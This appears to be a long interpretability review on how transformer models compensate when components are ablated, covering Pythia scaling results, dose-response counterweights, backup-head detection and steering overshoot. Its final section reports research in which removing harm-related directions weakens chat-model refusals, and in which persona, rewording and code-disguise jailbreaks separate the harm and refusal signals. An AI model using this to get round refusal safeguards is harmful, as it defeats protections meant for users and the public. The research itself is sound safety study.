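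How much rescaling contributes also depends on the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on a statement with the opposite truth value, and found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the units they checked. This swap replaces one signal with another, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. They see no conflict with Rushing and Nanda, whose ablations remove a signal and leave little in its place.

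### Neurons that stop erasing

To study the MLP part of self-repair, Rushing and Nanda looked at individual neurons. Some neurons partly erase what an earlier head has written. When that head is removed, these neurons erase less, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

One test of this idea used head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which sits just before the last MLP layer, and the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neurons that lowered it.

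A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer restored at least a tenth of the direct effect of head 30.8. But the important neurons change from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore can't identify the compensating neurons once and freeze the same set for every prompt.

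Sorting neurons by how much they repair also makes the layer's response look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly, some upward and some downward, and that these changes largely cancel. The neurons that repair the most can together contribute more than the total repair, so anti-erasure is only part of what the layer does.

### Adding up the response in six Pythia models

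*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* takes the name task from GPT-2 small to six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The models saw the same training data in the same order, which makes them well suited to comparisons of size. The researchers zeroed heads that retrieve the correct name from the prompt and scored each model by the same logit difference. They then accounted for the change in the score as follows:

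H = D − R − B − N

D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose. R is the support regained because copy-suppression heads push the correct name down less. B is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. H, the harm, is the fall in the score. R + B + N equals D − H, which is self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it, applied to a group of heads and a logit difference.

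This equation holds by construction, and the experiment measures its terms. To make the models comparable, the researchers adjusted each ablation on one set of prompts until it removed about 0.86 logits, then applied it unchanged to 2,000 new prompts. When removing whole heads did not give this amount, they weakened the last head instead of removing it. The table gives average results in logits, except for the last column, which gives self-repair as a share of the deficit.

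| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Rescaling N | Harm H | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

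In the 410M model, the ablated heads had been adding 0.797 logits in favour of the correct name. After the ablation, changes in the copy-suppression heads added 0.583 logits, changes in the other components added 0.161, and the rescaling added 0.120. These total 0.864, more than the 0.797 lost, so the score rose by 0.067.

In the three smaller models, removing heads whose output favours the correct name strengthened the preference for that name, a measured reversal called negative harm. In the three larger models, the same kind of ablation weakened the preference, but only by 54 to 68% of the direct contribution removed, which is ordinary masking.

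The reversals are small increases in the logit difference, of 0.03 to 0.23. The intact models already had logit differences of about 4 to 5 and preferred the correct name on at least 99% of prompts, so these increases could hardly produce more correct answers. An increase in the difference also does not show whether the correct name's logit went up or the repeated name's went down.

Two of the three reversals depend on the rescaling. If the final scale were held fixed, removing N, the harm would be 0.053 at 410M (a small loss), 0.001 at 1.4B (no effect) and −0.181 at 1B (a reversal). The rescaling matters here because the study used zero ablation, the method that disturbs the scale most. Scores rose in all three models, but only the 1B result shows later components overcorrecting by themselves.

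The reversal at 410M also depends on the type and severity of the damage. When zeroing heads caused a deficit of 0.5 logits, the score finished about 0.05 above its normal value. When the researchers instead rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, aiming for a similar deficit, 55% of the loss reached the output. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads, a heavier ablation, the model restored only about 80% of the deficit. Copy-suppression heads can release only as much suppression as they were applying, and they had released almost all of it by the time the tenth head was removed.

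### Blocking the backup heads

Adding up changes in direct contributions does not prove that those changes protected the prediction, so the researchers repeated the ablation while holding selected heads at their outputs from the intact model. This prevented those heads from responding to the ablation. The researchers defined the backup heads as the smallest set that supplied 90% of the positive response from attention heads on the earlier prompts. In another condition, they also held the copy-suppression heads.

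| Model | Backup heads held | Harm, all parts free | Harm, backup heads held | Harm, both kinds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

With both kinds of head held, the ablation lowered the score in every model. The reversals therefore depended on the responses of these heads. Holding only the backup heads was enough to remove the reversal at 410M and 1.4B. (At 1.4B, blocking also reduced the deficit to 0.707, so the comparison there is slightly uneven.)

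The 1B model behaved differently. One backup head supplied nearly all of the positive attention response, and attention heads together restored 1.106 logits, but holding the backup head fixed increased the harm by only 0.101. The copy-suppression heads probably explain the gap, because they suppress the correct name when the backup head writes it into the stream. When the backup head is held fixed, they have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression makes up for much of the lost support. This would also explain why their suppression did not weaken when every part was free to respond. Holding both kinds of head fixed prevents this compensation, and the harm rises to 0.815.

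The net totals also understate how much the larger models compensate. In the 12B model, the attention response was only 0.071 logits, but holding 34 backup heads fixed increased the harm by 0.297. This is probably because opposing changes cancel in the net figure and some heads act through later components as well as directly. In the 2.8B model, holding both kinds of head fixed raised the harm to 1.770, twice the deficit. An ordinary ablation of that model would have shown a harm of 0.476, about a quarter as much.

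### Whether compensation shrinks with size

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* argues that larger models restore less of a comparable loss. The clearest support is that the share restored drops from over 100% in the three smaller models to about a third at 6.9B and 12B. This is partly because the larger models have less suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads normally lower the score by about 1.1 logits (25%) at 410M, compared with 0.2 logits (5%) at 12B.

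Release cannot be the whole explanation, because it was close to zero in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other components made the repair. Models of neighbouring sizes reached more than full repair in two different ways. With only one trained model at each size, it is hard to tell an effect of size from a peculiarity of one training run.

The researchers suggest that small models overshoot their final score in earlier layers and that late suppression corrects this, so larger models need less of it. When they measured the score in the residual stream after each layer, the average in the four smaller models rose above its final value and then fell, while at 6.9B and 12B it was highest at the end. Suppression and overshoot broadly developed together during training, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. However, the overshoot disappeared from the averages of all six models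 when the researchers compared the correct name with the mean of all other tokens instead of with the repeated name.

Compression gave a similar trend, including in another family of models, Meta's OPT. When the researchers rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose with model size, from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B in Pythia, and from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B in OPT. But when they removed half of the heads at random, repair did not change steadily with size.

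The evidence supports a decline in compensation with model size on only one retrieval task, in two model families of up to 12 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss from its middle layers, more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B restored. The two studies differ in task, amount removed and replacement values, so their results do not contradict each other, but they do show that size alone does not determine how much an ablation will understate a component's effect.

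### Why models compensate at all

Compensation appears to waste capacity, because nobody removes parts of a model during ordinary use. *Interpretability in the Wild* proposed that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout. Dropout is not necessary, however, since McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or any method that randomly skips layers. Dropout could still strengthen compensation, as the earlier comparisons of GPT-2 with Pythia and GPT-Neo suggest.

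McGrath and colleagues offer a related conjecture, which they call natural dropout. If training updates occasionally damage a component, a network with backups will lose less performance when that happens, so training may favour such networks. None of the studies described here tested this.

Experiments with corrupted inputs provide some indirect evidence. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences, using only correct sequences. The models could still often predict the right number when part of the input was corrupted, so tolerance for damage can arise without training on damaged examples. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised the corruption level at which one model still got half its answers right from 40% to 90%. However, recovering from a corrupted input differs from recovering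 from a missing head, since the uncorrupted tokens may still contain all the information the model needs.

Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation called iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. If an early head fails to copy a name, the error is still there for a later head to reduce by copying the name itself. The later head needs no special mechanism for detecting failures, and self-repair is a by-product of how the model normally works.

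Several observations fit this account. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text, so they do more than replace ablated heads. They also start copying in the name task when researchers give them the version of the residual stream that the earlier name movers receive. Some heads respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the head contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. We would expect this if the output also signals that the task has already been done.

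Evidence from intact models supports the idea that layers revise what earlier layers wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 1 means identical ones). Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

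Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it strengthened the next layer's opposition, and reducing it weakened the opposition almost linearly. When they removed it completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The correction cancelled some directions almost exactly and reinforced others. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

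The pattern of correction between neighbouring layers was missing early in the pretraining of OLMo 7B, an openly documented model, but had appeared about a fifth of the way through. These models therefore learn it, and it isn't a fixed consequence of their architecture. The pattern was also absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers tentatively connect this absence to dropout, which would be strange if dropout were the main source of compensation. GPT-2 still repairs itself, however, so correction between neighbouring layers can't be the only source.

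Iterative inference does not describe every computation in a model. Some computations require particular heads to act in a fixed order, which leaves less room for a later head to take over. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. However, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found that removing the five main induction heads from GPT-2 small reduced its ability to copy a repeated sequence by 60.8%. Removing a group of 30 heads that included those five reduced it by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Other heads evidently support much of the copying that survives the smaller ablation. The comparison does not show whether those heads began to do more after the five were removed or were contributing all along.

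LayerNorm is the only source of self-repair that researchers can describe exactly. It rescales whatever input it receives, so its contribution can be explained without assuming that the repair is useful. Rushing and Nanda take this as a warning that other apparent repairs may also be side effects of pushing a model into unfamiliar states. In the Pythia study, however, LayerNorm supplied only 3 to 18% of the total repair, even under zero ablation.

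The evidence best fits the view that compensation is largely a by-product of ordinary processing, in which later parts of the model adjust to whatever is in the residual stream. Dropout may increase compensation, and the ablation method itself adds some. Ahmad and colleagues make the stronger claim that repair is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. A single ablation cannot test that claim.

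## Experiments that vary how much is removed, or remove two parts at once

If compensation happens because ablation releases an opposition already present in the model, a researcher could measure that opposition before ablating anything. If later parts instead switch on in response to the ablation, their role might not be detectable beforehand.

A single deletion gives only two measurements, one before and one after, and both accounts can fit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later unit contributes −2 to the right answer in the intact model and 0 after the deletion. The unit could be responding in proportion to the upstream signal, or it could stay at −2 until the signal drops below some threshold and then shut off. To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove the signal in steps.

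### Putting every intervention on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues did this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models classified short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They scored each classification by its margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

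The pairs make it possible to say how much of a unit's signal an intervention removes. Let a(x) be the unit's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m, and their difference is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the unit to any value v then amounts to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = +1 the unit has its normal value. At 0 its value is midway between the pair's two values and carries no information about whether the statement is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, so it signals the wrong answer as strongly as it normally signals the right one. At doses below −1 it signals the wrong answer even more strongly than the partner's value does.

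Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 5 on the true statement gives a dose of +0.5, which halves its signal.

### Measuring a later unit inside the disturbed model

Ahmad and colleagues first identified a core in each model, the one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. They then used only the weights to choose later units to watch, selecting those whose output vectors strongly raised or lowered the logits of words for truth or falsity, in English or another language. Of these 97 units, 81 came after a core neuron and so could respond to it.

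They measured each later unit's contribution with one intervention nested inside another:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose on one statement and record the margin.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and record the later unit's activation there.
3. Return to the first statement, with the core still at that dose, and give the later unit the activation recorded on the partner.

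The unit's contribution, E, is the fall in the margin between steps 1 and 3. E is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Both margins come from a model with the same disturbed core, so the damage from disturbing the core cancels out.

For doses between −1 and +1, the contributions fell close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes, using information from elsewhere, when the core carries no signal. It can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how the unit responds to the core. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning its support for the verdict falls as the core's signal grows, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on. The label depends only on the slope, so a counterweight can still support the verdict overall if its "own" term is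 large enough.

Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The other 13 are unresolved, of which seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

To test the line, the researchers fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used the fits to predict the results at +0.5 and −0.5 before running the experiment at those doses. The median error was 9% of each unit's range. The predictions explained from 65% (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama) of the variation in the new measurements. If a unit responded only above a threshold, its response would have stayed flat at small doses, but the averages showed no flat stretch.

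However, the straight line is an approximation. A slightly curved line fitted the new measurements considerably better, although allowing for the curve hardly changed the slopes. Because the new doses lay between the old ones, the test shows that the response is smooth rather than exactly linear. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of pairs, which could still look smooth if a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair. The result therefore does not rule out thresholds on individual prompts.

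### One counterweight, from opposition to support

Gemma's strongest counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 that promotes the word "wrong". The table shows the sum of the neuron's contributions on true and false statements, and the same sum for the model's margin. The third column gives the values obtained by extending the straight line fitted between −1 and +1.

| Dose on the core | Neuron's contribution | Straight-line value | Verdict margin |
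|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −2.1 | −1.9 | 9.5 |
| −1 (full swap) | +1.1 | +1.0 | 4.4 |
| −3 | +3.3 | +3.9 | −2.3 |
| −5 | +3.8 | +6.8 | −5.6 |
| −7 | +3.9 | +9.7 | −7.1 |

In the intact model, this neuron works against the correct verdict. Its opposition weakens as the core's signal weakens. At the neutral dose the line is at −0.4, so the neuron is still slightly opposed. The line crosses zero at a dose of about −0.3, and by the full swap the neuron supports the correct verdict. Its support levels off at +3.9 only under extreme doses, well after the model has switched to the wrong answer. The full change from −2.1 to +3.9 is therefore much larger than the change that occurs when the core merely loses its signal.

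The researchers calculate that this single neuron restores 17% of the margin that swapping the core erases on true statements, and 25% on false ones. In a check on 50 pairs, they swapped the core and then also gave the neuron its activation from the other statement in the pair. This lowered the remaining margin from 1.55 to 1.08 on true statements and from 2.80 to 2.19 on false ones.

In all four models, individual units changed from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, but the verdict margin still fell. The reversals occurred in single components, while each model's behaviour moved in the expected direction.

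### What a reversal of the whole verdict would require

The straight-line law makes it possible to work out how strong the counterweights would have to be for the behaviour to reverse. Let M be the margin summed over a true statement and its false partner, and let d be the core's own push on M for each unit of dose. If the later units' contributions simply add up, then

M(λ) = b + (d + Σγ)λ

where b is everything that does not depend on the core, and Σγ is the sum of the later units' slopes. (Each E compares a unit's activation with its opposite and so counts the unit's response twice, but M also covers two statements, so the factors cancel.) Weakening the core raises the margin only if d + Σγ is negative. The counterweights must therefore outweigh the core's own push and all the relays combined.

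The published margins give the actual value of d + Σγ, which is half the fall between the normal dose and the full swap.

| Model | Margin, intact | Margin, core swapped | Fall per unit of dose | Slope of strongest counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 | 2.06 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 | 2.56 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 | 5.15 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 | 3.28 | −0.40 |

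None of the models is close to a reversal. Gemma would need the equivalent of three and a half more neurons as strong as its strongest counterweight, and Llama would need more than sixty. These estimates are rough because each slope includes effects that pass through other units, so the slopes overlap. But the margin was measured directly, and it clearly fell in every model.

The earlier check on a claimed reversal was to strengthen the feature and see whether the behaviour weakens. That would need doses above +1, the normal value, and Ahmad and colleagues tested none.

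The same arithmetic applies to the core's importance. Ahmad and colleagues report that the core carries 53 to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict, based on how far the margin falls under a full swap. But a full swap removes the core's support for the right answer and adds equal support for the wrong one. If the margin falls linearly as more of the core is swapped, neutralising the core would lower it by only about half as much, or 26 to 28%.

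### Where ordinary ablations land

With the dose formula, a researcher can calculate how far each of the usual ablation methods moves a unit on a given prompt.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the unit's midpoint is zero. For the invented neuron with activations of 6 and 2, zeroing gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice the strength of a full swap. On the false statement it gives +2, doubling the neuron's normal signal. A researcher who thought the ablation had removed the signal would have strengthened it in half the cases. The verdict on false statements could therefore improve without any compensation in the model.

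Mean ablation is neutral on average when the reference prompts contain equal numbers of both kinds. The dose for a particular pair can still be extreme, because the formula divides by Δ, which is small when the unit barely distinguishes the two statements. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. With resample ablation, a replacement from the same class leaves the dose near +1, and one from the opposite class moves it to around −1. Averaging over many replacements therefore mixes prompts where the signal barely changed with prompts where it flipped.

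A steep slope in a later unit could explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw in self-repair, because small differences in dose would produce large differences in the unit's response. This explanation is plausible, but Ahmad and colleagues did not apply their scale to Rushing and Nanda's measurements.

Zero and mean ablation both give a unit the same value on true and false statements, so later units receive no class signal from it. Under the straight-line law, that can release a counterweight's opposition but cannot reverse the core's signal. The swap could reverse it because it moved true and false statements in opposite directions.

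### What the dose experiments leave open

Ahmad and colleagues found that a unit's response is partly predictable from the weights. For each later unit, they measured how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights that unit uses to read the stream. More closely aligned units tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment does not predict the exact slope or whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it is not specific evidence about compensation.

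The counterweights were also present before instruction tuning. In the base versions of all four models, the main counterweights responded to the core in the same direction. This suggests that they come from pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

The study covers one task, with one-word answers read at a single token position, so it does not show how counterweights behave while a model writes a longer response. The researchers selected units whose output vectors relate to readable words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common either type is in a whole model. The selection could also have missed units that act only after damage, a possibility that Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge they have not ruled out.

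### Removing a second part after the first

Gong and colleagues approached the problem by removing two parts instead of varying the dose. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), starts with a set of components that a researcher already considers important, called the primary set. It ablates each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already gone:

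score = size of the effect without the primary set − size of the effect with it

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, while a backup scores high.

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect across the model's whole prediction rather than by one logit difference. They take the change in every token's logit and calculate how much these changes vary across the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens that had a higher probability in the intact model. A change that moves all the logits by the same amount counts as zero because it doesn't change the probabilities.

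They tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight known backup heads as the correct answers. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
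| Best method based on gradients in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablate each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx, the difference between the two conditions | 0.941 |

The ranking is good but imperfect, with four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads and about six in the top twenty. To test whether removing any similar heads would give the same result, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effects on the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, recovery fell to about 0.40, so CoAx evidently detects heads related to the particular ones removed.

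Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads' response protects the answer. Removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference by 0.28. When they also held the eight backup heads at their normal outputs, it fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers alone therefore showed only about a third of the loss that occurs without the backups' response.

Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, which covered four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding heads chosen by CoAx to an incomplete account of how the model repeats sequences improved that account more than adding random heads did. The CoAx heads did better than the next most obvious candidates, other heads of the type that continues repeated sequences, in only five of the eight models.

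CoAx also misses compensation from suppressors that stop suppressing. It ranks components by how much their effects grow, and these suppressors' effects shrink, so they land near the bottom. In GPT-2 small, the compensation it misses is at least as large as the kind it finds. After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose by 1.11, from +0.57 to +1.68, and that of all other heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39.

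### Two readings of the same heads

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant parts that become active after damage. Ahmad and colleagues, who also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, describe backup as the release of a coupling that was already active. They paired each prompt with a copy that swapped the two names, treated two of the three name movers (9.6 and 9.9) as the core, and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup head, 11.2, at −0.13.

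The response of the other negative name mover, 11.10, fell and then rose as the dose changed, so it at first seemed to be an exception to the law. When the researchers swapped 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been masking most of the connection, much as the two heads mask each other's effects under ablation.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues use a toy model in which the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the primary signal and b is the backup. In the intact model q is 1, so removing the backup changes nothing. If q falls to 0.5, removing the backup lowers the output by 0.5, and if q falls to 0, it lowers the output by 1. The backup is dormant in the intact model, but its importance grows at a fixed rate as q falls. A part can therefore be connected to the signal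 it replaces even when it has no effect in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues' own data show a similar steady response in the real heads. They scaled down the three name movers in steps and, at each step, measured the average drop in logit difference when they ablated a backup head.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Further fall from ablating a backup head |
|---|---|---|
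| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

The backups' importance is above zero before any removal and rises by about 0.014 at each step, with no sign of a threshold. This pattern fits a connection that is always present better than one that turns on only after enough has been removed, though averaging over heads and prompts could again hide individual thresholds.

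Other measurements suggest that the backups can be recognised before ablation. In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers identifies the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as well as CoAx does. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96, but requires knowing what name movers do. Gong and colleagues use a toy model to prove that measuring a perfect backup's own effect can fail to reveal it, but their proof doesn't rule out identifying the backup from something else in the intact model.

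Calling these heads counterweights can also mislead, because the word suggests that they write against the correct name. As a group, the backup heads support that name in the intact model, but they support it less when the name movers' signal is strong, which is why their slopes are negative. Only the negative heads, such as 10.7, write against the correct name.

The studies differ over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear case of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of only −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. Removing the third name mover, 10.0, cannot explain the difference, because 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.6 and cannot influence it. The difference may come from the methods, since Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and measured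 a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped them and measured a total effect, which later suppressors could reduce. Ahmad and colleagues also report that all ten heads have reliable slopes under a different choice of reference activations. A proper comparison would apply one measure to 10.6 at several doses.

The evidence so far suggests that most of the compensation in this circuit is a standing response that grows as the signal weakens. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' main claim for the units they tested, but it does not show that every backup works this way. A single later part would be a counterexample if, on individual prompts, it stayed flat when little of the signal was removed and then responded sharply when more was removed.

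### Subtracting more than was there

Negative steering can go wrong in a way that looks like compensation even when later parts of the model don't respond to the change. The simplest case is a concept direction that feeds straight into the output scores, or logits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built this way, Steerling-8B. It has a layer of labelled concepts just before the step that produces the logits, so each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Users suppress a concept by editing its contribution directly.

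Suppose a concept has strength c and direction v, and let w be the vector that the model uses to score a particular token. The concept adds c(v·w) to that token's logit. Subtracting αv changes this to

(c − α)(v·w)

When α equals c, the concept contributes nothing. When α exceeds c, the edit overshoots, and the concept's contribution changes sign for every token. It then lowers the scores of tokens aligned with the concept, for which v·w is positive, and raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way.

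In an invented example, a concept has strength 2, an aligned token has v·w = 1 and an opposed token has v·w = −0.5. Normally the concept adds 2 to the aligned token's logit and subtracts 1 from the opposed token's. Subtracting 2 from the concept's strength brings both contributions to zero. Subtracting 5 changes the contribution to −3 for the aligned token and +1.5 for the opposed one. The model may then produce words associated with the concept's opposite, although nobody asked for them and no later component responded to the change.

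Overshooting is hard to avoid with a fixed steering strength because the concept's strength, c, varies between prompts. Subtracting 3 leaves 2 where c is 5, but gives −2 where c is 1. A researcher who tests only one steering strength may therefore see the concept weaken on some prompts and its opposite appear on others. Directional ablation avoids this error by subtracting exactly the amount present on each prompt, but zero may not be the neutral value, as we saw with single neurons on the dose scale.

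When the edit is made in an earlier layer, overshoot and compensation can occur together, because later parts of the model also respond to the reversed signal. Recording the concept's strength before and after each edit shows whether the edit pushed it past zero. Overshoot is the simpler explanation if the unexpected behaviour appears only past zero, but it cannot be the cause if the behaviour appears while part of the concept's normal signal remains.

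## Removing harm-related features in open-weight chat models

Most of the reversals described so far left the models' answers unchanged. In chat models, removing a feature can reverse behaviour more directly. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model can do this selectively only if something inside it represents that a request is dangerous. If a feature that represents "this is harmful" helps cause the refusal, removing it can make the model answer requests it used to decline.

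Removing a harm-related feature from an open-weight chat model can make the model behave more harmfully, even if the feature is labeled correctly and no later part of the model overcompensates for the removal.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

This explanation requires a model to represent harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for the two signals in five families of chat models, following earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. They computed a direction for each signal as the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at a later token in the chat template, where the model is about to reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in late layers.

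Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, can change the harmfulness and refusal signals separately. Prompts that give the model a persona left the harmfulness signal high and the refusal signal low, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Reworded requests left the harmfulness signal low and the refusal signal high, and requests disguised as code lowered both. The harmfulness signal also reappeared while the models were writing harmful answers, even when it had been low during the prompt.

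These measurements do not show that refusal depends on the harm signal. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models so that both directions become active on harmful prompts, and the average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals, so the stronger link between the signals may not be the only cause of the drop.

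*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Copying activity from the model's run on one request into its run on the other shifts two internal readings, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activity along a few directions that represent moral content, and measured what share of the full shift remained.

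| Moral directions copied | Share of shift in judgement | Share of shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Judgement kept shifting as more moral directions were copied, but the shift in refusal stopped growing after three. Copying a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the shift in refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal, and only a little on the rest of what the model represents about right and wrong.

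The contrast between the two columns is not statistically secure, because Reblitz-Richardson's interval for it runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment also measured internal readings instead of actual refusals, which are rare in OLMo-3. In one test, the model refused only about 17% of the most severe requests.

How much removing refusal affects moral judgement depends on the model. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing refusal also lowered the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%, far more than random ablations did.

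The Llama results also show how intervening at a late layer can hide a refusal's dependence on harm recognition. At layer 16, adding harmful content raised the refusal reading by 0.142, but removing it changed the reading by −0.014, indistinguishable from zero. In earlier layers, removal had a consistent effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama settles on a refusal earlier than OLMo-3 does. Ablating the harm signal after that point could have no effect even if the refusal had depended on it. A null result from a single layer is therefore weak evidence that harm recognition doesn't matter.

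### Refusals after the removal of a harm direction

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tested how removing a harm-related direction affects whether models actually refuse. For each layer, they found the direction that best separates harmful prompts from safe ones. They removed this direction at a single layer while the model wrote 50-token responses to 200 jailbreak prompts that it would normally refuse. A safety classifier labeled each response as a refusal or compliance. The table gives the percentage of refusals.

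| Harm direction removed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| At an early layer | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| At a middle layer | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| At a late layer | 88.0% | 86.5% |

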